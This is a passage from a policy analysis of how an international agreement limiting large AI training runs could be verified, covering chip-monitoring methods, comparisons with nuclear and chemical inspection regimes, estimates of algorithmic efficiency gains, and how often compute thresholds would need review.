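A review can change which methods inspectors are supposed to use, but the change has no effect until the equipment is in place. Most of these methods could work with chips already installed, though some would take much longer to introduce than others.

| Method | Question it helps to answer | What installed chips would need | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
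| Registers and physical inspections | Where the chips are and whether they are running | Nothing | As soon as inspectors have access |
| Signal delay | Where the chips are | Software, on chips that can keep a key secret | In about a year |
| Outside power sensors | Whether the chips are running and what they are computing | A sensor on each power cable | After trials on many chips |
| Limits on connections | Whether a large distributed run is possible | Minor changes to network equipment | After testing on site |
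| Signed reports | What the chips are computing | Nothing on chips with the feature; replacement of others | Now, for less sensitive work |
| Secure processor beside the chip | What the chips are computing | An added processor and enclosure | After up to two years of design and testing, plus installation |
| Re-running samples | What the chips were computing | Complete records of the work | Once the parties have a data centre they all trust |

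The one-year estimate for signal delay is consistent with other work on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) presents methods that governments could introduce in about a year. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also give officials up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips.

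Algorithms would keep improving while new monitoring hardware was being installed, so reviewers would have to choose a method suited to the size of training run that will matter once installation is complete. Until then, they could require more physical inspections, which do not need new hardware.

Methods that need new chips would take longer still. Suppose every new chip had a required feature, the total number of chips doubled each year, and owners kept all their old ones. After three years, seven-eighths of all chips would have the feature, but the number without it would not have changed. Monitors therefore could not just wait for the old chips to become a small share of the total. They would have to fit the old chips with something else, keep them under inspection, or take them out of use.

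## How chip-level detection differs from other verification technologies

Inspectors who check for nuclear and chemical weapons mostly measure properties that don't change, such as the radiation plutonium gives off. Chip-level detection also uses physical measurements, such as the power a chip draws, but the danger of a given amount of computing depends on software that developers keep improving. A compute-monitoring regime therefore must review its rules more often than the older regimes, even if its sensors work perfectly.

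### Five questions about each technology

The table compares chip-level detection with four older technologies, starting with the seismic and radionuclide (radioactivity) stations of the test-ban network.

| Technology | Trace of the forbidden act | Visible from a distance or afterwards? | Do permitted and forbidden uses look alike? | Secrets at risk | Who controls the instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
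| Seismic and radionuclide monitoring | Vibrations, radioactive gas and particles | Both | Small tests can resemble earthquakes | Few, unless inspectors visit the site | Mostly operators outside the suspected country |
| Measurement of nuclear material | Radiation, weight and mix of isotopes | At close range, but particles can remain for years | Bomb material differs from most reactor fuel, but one plant can make both | Plant layouts and industrial processes | Inspectors, on the operator's site |
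| Chemical sampling | The chemical and its breakdown products | From samples, sometimes long afterwards | Some agents have no civilian use, but many ingredients do | Trade secrets of chemical plants | Inspectors |
| Satellite imagery | Buildings, vehicles and heat | From a distance, and later in stored images | Missile silos are distinctive, but a data centre looks the same whatever it computes | Few | The observing country |
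| Chip-level detection | Power use, network traffic and signed reports | Rarely from a distance, and afterwards only in records | Often | Models, data, customers and national computing capacity | Often the monitored party |

Monitoring a nuclear test ban is the easiest task in most respects, because a country cannot stop an explosion from shaking the ground beyond its borders. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. However, the record includes only a few known attempts at serious violations, and any that went undetected would be missing from it.

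Computing leaves far less evidence than nuclear work. If eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, inspectors can still discover the loss at the next stocktaking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes how they can find traces of undeclared nuclear activity by sampling the environment for contamination. But a chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer questions. An inspector who arrives late has to rely on records from the time or on finding the model itself. This is a strong reason to record chip activity continuously, even if inspectors visit only occasionally.

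Permitted and forbidden uses are also harder to tell apart with AI chips. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They conclude that an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector only has to find out whether a substance is present. This somewhat overstates the difference, since chemical inspectors also visit plants that make ordinary industrial products. Under a compute threshold, the inspector only has to determine how large a training run was, but reviewers then have to decide whether the threshold is still set at the right level.

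The National Institute for Public Policy objects more broadly that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, a method that does not suit a general-purpose technology like AI. This is a good argument against a treaty limiting AI as a whole, but it is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of countable chips. The objection would be somewhat stronger if dangerous capabilities came mainly from new uses of existing models.

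Who controls the measuring instrument matters because the monitored party may want it to give false readings. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, including tampering with surveillance, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another site while inspectors are present. An AI operator could do much the same, for example by filling empty racks with borrowed chips before inspectors count them. Signed reports from a chip add a further problem because the operator has physical possession of the chip. A power sensor owned by the inspector is closer to an IAEA camera or seal, though it still has to be installed in the operator's building.

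Satellites avoid this problem because the observing country owns them, but they can only show that a site exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using infrared cameras to look for the heat of data centres. It also describes how an operator might evade detection by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant.

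### Why rules about chips go out of date faster

Inspectors have to work out from an instrument's reading what activity caused it, and then how dangerous that activity is. For nuclear material, the second step has barely changed in decades. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary both put the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Those amounts may be wrong, but any error is probably about as large now as it was in 2001.

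For AI chips, the second step changes whenever developers find a better way to train. Even if a sensor counted the operations in a run exactly, inspectors could infer less from that count each year about what the resulting model can do. The first step can change too, because new chips, number formats and training methods alter the pattern of power use. Kimpson's monitor needed a new recording for each new kind of permitted work.

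A review of chip monitoring has to test both the instruments and the threshold. Engineers can test the instruments with known training jobs. To test the threshold, reviewers need to know what models trained just below it can do. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would provide useful evidence of this by monitoring and evaluating models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect this work to show how far algorithms have advanced despite the restrictions on research.

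### When older regimes faced new technology

Older verification regimes have also faced technical change. The OPCW's experts confirmed the identity of the Novichok poison 39 days after the Salisbury attack, but members took 27 months to add such agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The laboratories could keep up because a molecule has a fixed structure that chemists can measure. A new agent also leaves the existing entries valid, because it doesn't change how poisonous sarin is, whereas a better training algorithm changes how capable a model developers can train under every compute threshold.

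Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. They conclude that inspectors of AI would have to revise their protocols continuously.

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel. Early plants, which forced uranium gas through membranes, needed huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Gas centrifuges use a small fraction of the power and can fit underground. An analyst looking for the old kind of plant could easily miss the new kind, much as better algorithms could let a smaller, less visible cluster train the same model. But centrifuges did not reduce the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, and they can leave traces for inspectors to find.

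The IAEA still had to change its methods. According to Baker, its inspections concentrated on the sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections. In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2. It could introduce some measures under its existing authority, such as environmental sampling at places its inspectors already visited. Other measures required new legal powers, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

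The reform took four years even though the amount of material needed for a bomb stayed the same. A compute regime would have to deal with new ways of hiding a training run while the amount of compute needed for a dangerous run was also falling.

### From nuclear timeliness goals to checking intervals

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts. It does not count the time needed to transport the material or assemble the weapon.

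The 2001 glossary says the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and it sets these goals for countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, not yet used in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
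| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The match is only approximate. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could finish the conversion about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The IAEA may also accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The 2022 edition describes detection time more flexibly, as an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a possible path to a weapon.

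The same reasoning works for a training run. Assume the operator already has the chips, code and data, so that only the run itself remains:

Time needed = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For the largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft, at 50% utilisation, the calculation is:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) = 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

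Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days under the draft. In that time, one H100 at 50% utilisation performs 3.85 × 10^21 FLOP, so 260 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run between two updates. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, 130 chips would be enough.

Besides the register, inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously, and governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 90-day interval between updates matters if those measures fail, for example if an operator secretly removes 260 chips after one update and returns them before the next. A shorter interval would not expose chips that the operator had never declared.

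A ban on further training of existing models is harder to check, because its threshold is only 10^23 FLOP. The 260 chips would reach it in nine days, and an operator with 26 H100s, ten more than the limit for unmonitored clusters, would reach it in 90 days.

Better algorithms shorten all of these times. The next table again assumes that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, with utilisation still at 50%.

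| Years since the threshold was set | FLOP for the original capability | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 260 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 90 days | 260 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 30 days | 87 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.3 months | 10 days | 29 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 3.3 days | 10 |

After about two and a half years, 16 H100s could produce the original capability within 90 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could do so after 1.9 years. Both dates fall before the first review conference in MIRI's draft, which schedules one every three years. If the draft's restrictions on research worked, it would take longer for 16 H100s to become sufficient.

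More frequent checks can make up for some of this change in declared clusters, but not in clusters of 16 chips or fewer, because the draft does not require their owners to declare them. To cover these smaller clusters, the parties would have to review the rules and lower the size limit.

Inspectors also need to find a run early enough for governments to stop it. If governments took 30 days to confirm a violation and intervene, inspectors would have to check at least every 60 days to catch a 90-day run in time. A year later, the equivalent run would take only 30 days, leaving no time for a periodic check.

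*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason the available time shrinks. Gan models two countries that pause AI development while their computing hardware keeps doubling every six months. The trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it secretly resumed work. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more hardware.

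The countries would have to pay for more monitoring to deter such a secret advance. In the main example, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what one of them gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, whereas doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These results rest on assumed values, so they do not predict how long a real pause would last, but they suggest that a schedule of checks could become inadequate even if algorithms stopped improving.

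Regulators also have to decide how likely detection should be. The IAEA plans its checks of nuclear material accounts using a 90% chance of detection for its high level and 20% for its low level. It usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less for each statistical test. A chip monitor that made a separate decision every five seconds would need a much lower rate, since 5% would mean 864 false alarms per chip per day.

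### The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American officials wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders feared the inspectors would spy.

In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted on-site inspections in principle and offered two or three a year. Kennedy replied that the United States had already reduced its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Khrushchev believed an American ambassador had offered two to four, which Kennedy denied. Kennedy would accept reasonable security measures during the inspectors' journeys. He also conceded that a suspicious event might occur near a sensitive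 military site, and hoped the two sides could agree on how to handle that.

By April 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the Western countries wanted seven, according to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first, but Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan thought they had to settle most of the inspection procedures before they could agree on it. They suggested a quota covering several years instead of one. A press report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said the offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, an average of just over four a year.

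Scientific evidence alone could not determine whether three or seven inspections a year was the right number. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained events a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. They could improve those odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but governments would still have to decide how large a chance was enough to deter a test.

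Better instruments narrowed the disagreement over inspections for underground nuclear tests. A March 1963 article in The Harvard Crimson argued that advances in seismology had weakened the American case for seven inspections, though the government maintained that a country could still hide tests below five kilotons. Technical progress mainly helped the inspectors in that dispute. Better sensors also help inspectors monitor AI training, but progress in algorithms helps operators who want to hide a run.

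The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Both countries continued testing underground for decades. A compute agreement could avoid a similar dispute by covering only data centres that satellites can find, but operators would then have a reason to move their training to smaller sites.

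### Why more assurance can expose more secrets

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, uses the 1963 dispute as a warning for AI treaties. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are, and how a company organises its most valuable work.

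According to Daley, better analysis increases the risk that monitoring will reveal sensitive information. Even a series of short compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring records and power data. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by analysing stored reports with future AI systems. It may therefore withhold information, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the same uncertainty to demand stricter proof, so a better monitor could make an agreement less likely.

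This concern has precedents. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed Cold War agreements, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national technical means, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Gan's calculation counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it does not account for this concern.

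Governments have nevertheless accepted considerable exposure. From 1988, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. They could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory. That limit worked because a missile is too large to leave in a small vehicle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so somebody could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can learn something from a data centre's power and network connections without going inside, but Scher and colleagues think they would probably need more.

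### The case for privacy-preserving verification

Baker replies that inspectors may be able to check chips without seeing what an operator wants to protect. If engineers can make such methods secure and affordable, the remaining concerns would resemble those that governments accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones.

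In principle, the most private method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An operator might use one to show that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without disclosing the model or its data. These proofs currently require too much computation to be practical for large workloads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that they need 500,000 times as much computation as the work they verify, so a chip would need almost six days to prove one second of its own work.

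Cheaper methods give weaker protection or require more trust. If chips signed reports of their work, inspectors might need to check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, but both governments would have to trust the hardware.

Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what its output reveals. The proof cannot prevent a rival from combining that output with other intelligence, and it does not determine how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The timing of reports may also reveal information, even if each report contains almost nothing. Daily reports could give more warning of a forbidden run than monthly ones, but they could also show more about a laboratory's normal schedule.

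The privacy methods answer part of Daley's argument, and they seem strongest for narrow facts such as a chip's location or the total computation in a run. They are less convincing when inspectors need to know what kind of work the chips did, because that information overlaps with the secrets the methods are meant to protect. Daley proposes a requirement called "filterability", under which the inspected party could check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but acknowledges that it is unproven against a determined government.

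Joint tests could provide better evidence before governments commit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley recommends much shorter cycles for AI, starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. These would measure how much each system detects, how much it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

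## How long a compute threshold can go without review

If developers keep improving their algorithms at the historical rate, and governments need half a year to act on new evidence, a ban on large training runs may need a new threshold about every six months. Some researchers have measured much faster progress since 2023, and at that pace no fixed review schedule would keep up. Both conclusions depend on the threshold's purpose and how much error the ban can tolerate.

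### Two pressures on the same number

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, since a developer could otherwise train a dangerous model without crossing it. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that lowering the threshold stops working once developers can train such a model on a cluster too small to monitor.

Larger training runs are a reason to raise a compute threshold. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, if only the largest run reaches a threshold today, the largest run in two years would use about 25 times the threshold amount. Many more models would cross it, and an office with the staff to examine a handful would fall behind.

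The growth figure depends on which models researchers count. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth for a broader group of notable models. Growth may also be slowing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

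Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the regime's purpose. A ban on models above some level of danger has to lower its threshold as models reach that level with less training compute. A rule meant to pick out the few most advanced models, as the European Commission's outside experts recommended, has to raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow. Suppose both regimes start at 10^25 FLOP, training efficiency improves threefold a year, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year. After two years, the ban needs a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the other rule needs 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 225 times as high. A government that wanted to do both would need two thresholds.

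Mistakes matter more under a ban, because correcting the threshold later doesn't remove a dangerous model somebody has already trained. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and that governments could hardly verify that its owner had deleted every copy.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Scher and colleagues take their threefold yearly figure from a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, for models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data:

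Error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treated better algorithms as if they increased N and D by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated that percentage from the data. By that estimate, the computation needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year.

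*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability with test scores instead. A single test is little use over many years because models soon score close to 100%, so the paper combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. On this scale, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

The models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them separates the effect of size from the effect of algorithms. Within these families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time the computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). Among the leading models of successive years, better algorithms and data added 0.297 points a year. To match one year's gain through computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times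 as much computation.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. For each score level, it tracked how the smallest amount of compute any model had used to reach that level fell over time. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

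Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba show how such a high figure can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computation to train, and did better on tests. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

| Yearly improvement | Stated range | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Prediction error |
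| 6 times | 1 to 50 times | Mostly pre-training | Combined test scores, with 12 Llama models used to isolate the effect of size |
| 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around a best guess of 20 | Some gains from post-training too, 2023–2025 | Least computation used to reach each score level |
| 10 times | 2 to 50 times | All training | Informal judgement by the author of the Epoch AI post |

Other figures tend to be near the low end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold.

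### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's analysis measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Other researchers want to know how much the best models would improve from better algorithms alone. Catching up can be faster, because the later developer knows the result is possible and can train on the earlier model's answers.

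Learning from another model in this way, called distillation, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the larger model's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, while MIRI's analysis included them. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a threshold tied to a fixed capability. MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use, so a developer could distill them unless the treaty's rules on training methods prevented it.

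The data are also poor, because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used and a few models can change the result. The three Llama families, taken separately, give improvements of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. In MIRI's analysis, the rates for different score levels ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time, and according to Epoch AI, correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

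A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had caused the high figures. When the analyst removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point but still did not accept that the method was reliable, and added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests.

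The two then made predictions about a model that DeepSeek had trained in 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The analyst expected somebody to match its score a year later with a 20th of the computation, and the critic expected about a 13th. Neither prediction has been confirmed, but even the critic expected much faster progress on this measure than threefold a year.

Researchers also disagree about where the efficiency gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save more computation in larger runs. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Developers could therefore have become more efficient partly by enlarging their runs, without inventing much. If so, a ban that stopped runs from growing would also make its threshold go out of date more slowly.

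That would help a ban, but there is little evidence for it. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the limit in MIRI's draft. Epoch AI's author thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a fixed limit. Until researchers settle the question, anyone planning a ban should test its schedule against several rates, including 16-fold, instead of relying on the threefold figure.

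### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and distributed training

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The estimates above capture the resulting efficiency gains poorly because companies publish little about the computation involved. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models brought a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Ordinary progress, at threefold a year, would take about two years to produce a gain that large, so a similar jump could leave a threshold badly out of date soon after a review.

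A training threshold also does not count the extra computing a reasoning model uses to answer. MIRI's analysis compared models at their highest reasoning effort, so more computing during use may offset part of the measured reduction in training compute. According to Barnett, this would matter less if dangerous performance required a lot of computing per answer, since only large, monitored clusters could supply it. Otherwise, governments might have to monitor how people use models. Scher and Thiergart also thought that international rules might eventually have to focus on post-training or use, in which case reviewers who adjusted only the training threshold would be tracking the wrong quantity.

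Distributed training lets a developer spread the same number of operations over many small sites. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If a developer linked 100 clusters of that size and ran the chips at half their peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 15 days. Even if slow connections halved the speed again, the run would take only 29 days, compared with four years on a single cluster at half its peak speed.

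A lower compute threshold would not catch training distributed across unmonitored clusters. Barnett suggests limiting these clusters' memory, reducing their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Reviewers would therefore have to reconsider the limit on cluster size along with the threshold. Progress in distributed training could make that urgent even in a year when algorithms barely improved.

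### The longest tolerable interval

A simple formula gives the limit these rates place on the time between reviews. Let g be the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. Let k be the total factor by which it can fall before models below the threshold become dangerous. For example, if a government thinks models become dangerous at 3 × 10^24 FLOP with current algorithms and sets its threshold at 10^24, k is 3. Let L be the decision lag in years.

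Reviewers choose a threshold using evidence up to a certain date. It enters into force L years later and stays there for T years, until the next one replaces it. By then the evidence is T + L years old, and the computation needed has fallen by a factor of g^(T + L). The threshold stays within the margin if that factor is no larger than k, so the longest tolerable interval is:

T = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) − L

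With k = 3, g = 3 and a lag of half a year, T is 1 − 0.5 years, or six months. The table lists T for other values.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Margin of 3, lag of 6 months | Margin of 10, lag of 6 months | Margin of 3, lag of 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 19 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 6 weeks | 9 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | No interval is short enough | 4 months | 3.5 months |
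| 60 times | No interval is short enough | 3 weeks | 2 months |

The formula gives a negative number when no review interval is short enough. If the computation needed falls 16-fold a year, it falls fourfold during a six-month lag, so a threshold with a margin of 3 is already too high when it takes effect. With that margin and lag, the same happens at any rate above ninefold a year, including the tenfold guess in the Epoch AI post. More frequent reviews would not help, but a larger margin or a faster decision would.

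Even at the slowest of these rates, the lag before a threshold takes effect can use up the margin by itself. At threefold a year, a compute threshold with the 21-month lag of the Novichok listing would be out of date by a factor of nearly seven when it took effect.

The formula also works for a rule that follows the largest training runs, if g is the yearly growth of those runs. With fivefold growth and a six-month lag, the longest interval is about two months for a margin of 3 and 11 months for a margin of 10. A reporting rule can probably accept the larger margin, since the main drawback is extra paperwork. A yearly review like California's would then be about right for such a rule but too slow for most of the bans in the table.

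This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes steady progress, but Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also assumes that reviewers know g, but published estimates of it differ by a factor of 20. k is the hardest value to choose because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

### The three-year conference in MIRI's draft

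Scher and colleagues chose three years for their review conference, instead of the five years common in arms-control treaties, because AI changes quickly, and they say the period may need to be shorter still. With a six-month lag, a threshold that governments changed only at these conferences would rest on evidence up to three and a half years old. By then, the computation needed to reach a given capability would have fallen 47-fold if it fell threefold a year, and about 530-fold if it fell sixfold a year. With a five-year cycle and the same lag, it would fall 420-fold even at the slower rate.

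After a fall that large, governments might have no threshold they could enforce. One H100 running for a year at half its peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a 64th of the draft's limit of 10^24. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after 3.8 years a single chip could do the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP run in one year. Reaching that point would take 2.3 years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and 18 months if it improved 16-fold.

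Supporters of the draft can reply that its restrictions on research would slow the drift. The draft would also limit runs above 10^22 FLOP to approved methods, including methods for preparing data. With a margin of 3 and a six-month lag, the three-year interval is short enough only if efficiency improves by no more than a factor of 1.37 a year. To keep improvement that slow, the restrictions would have to prevent most of the progress developers have been making.

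Barnett thinks some research restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, but lists several ways they could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let inspectors into secret programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers would achieve much less. The approved list would hold back declared runs more reliably than secret ones, which are the most important runs for a ban to prevent.

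The draft's margin may also be larger than 3. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, which they did not consider dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Barnett treats existing AI systems as not catastrophically dangerous. If that is true even of models trained with 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 FLOP has a margin of at least 100. The longest interval between reviews would then be 3.7 years at threefold annual progress, about two years at sixfold and 14 months at 16-fold. A conference every three years would be frequent enough only at the threefold rate, and only if existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

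Governments would not have to wait for the conference to change the thresholds. The draft lets its technical body propose new ones at any time and, in an emergency, apply them immediately for 30 days. This makes the three-year interval much less worrying, because the conference would review the whole agreement and the thresholds could change in between. But the draft doesn't require anyone to reconsider the thresholds sooner. It could require a technical review every six months, for example, while leaving the conference at three years.

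Negotiators could also write an expected decline into the threshold. If the threshold automatically fell threefold every year, reviewers would only have to correct the difference between that rate and the real one. With real progress of sixfold a year, a margin of 3 and a six-month lag, the longest interval would rise from six weeks to 13 months. At 16-fold, a review every eight weeks would be enough, whereas without the automatic decline no schedule would be frequent enough. But if the research restrictions succeeded, the threshold would fall faster than necessary and forbid harmless work.

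### What frequent reviews cost

The formula gives the longest interval a regime can tolerate, but a shorter one may be cheaper overall. Reviews use up experts' time, and outdated rules cause losses of their own, such as missed models or pointless paperwork. Suppose each review costs c. Suppose also that losses from outdated rules are zero just after a review and then increase steadily, so that the yearly rate of loss grows by h with every year that passes. With reviews every T years, the average yearly cost is:

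Cost per year = c ÷ T + h × T ÷ 2

The first part falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c ÷ h)

Suppose a review costs $2 million and the yearly rate of loss grows by $16 million for each year since the last review. The cheapest interval is then √(4 ÷ 16) years, or six months, and the total cost is $8 million a year. Yearly reviews would cost $10 million a year, only a quarter more, but reviews every three years would cost nearly $25 million a year. A regime therefore doesn't need to find the exact interval, as long as it avoids one that is several times too long.

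The cheapest interval also depends on the cost of a review. If changing the threshold required a $20 million diplomatic conference, the cheapest interval in the example would be 19 months. This is a reason to assign routine updates to a small technical panel and keep large conferences for broader questions.

Adding a decision lag of length L to the model raises the cost by h × L a year but doesn't change the cheapest review interval. In the example, a six-month lag would add $8 million a year, as much as the reviews and the other losses combined. A government that already reviews its threshold every six months would save more by acting faster on the results than by reviewing more often.

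This model is also only an illustration, and it omits considerations that favour longer intervals. Frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, and each review gives them another chance to lobby for a weaker rule. MIRI's draft offers some protection against such lobbying, since the United States and China would both have to agree before a relaxed threshold could last. A review can also end without agreement, in which case the regime spends resources on it and keeps the old threshold.

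A bigger weakness is that the cost model assumes losses grow steadily until the next review stops them. A dangerous AI model would still exist after officials corrected the threshold, and no realistic saving on reviews would make up for that. For a ban, the tolerable drift should therefore set the maximum interval, and officials should use the cost model only to decide whether to review more often. A reporting rule can give more weight to cost.

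## Events that start a review early

An update trigger lets officials respond to a new training method without waiting for the next scheduled review. To work, it needs a reliable measurement, a deadline, and a consequence if officials miss the deadline. MIRI's draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check, but it sets no consequence for evidence that a compute threshold is out of date.

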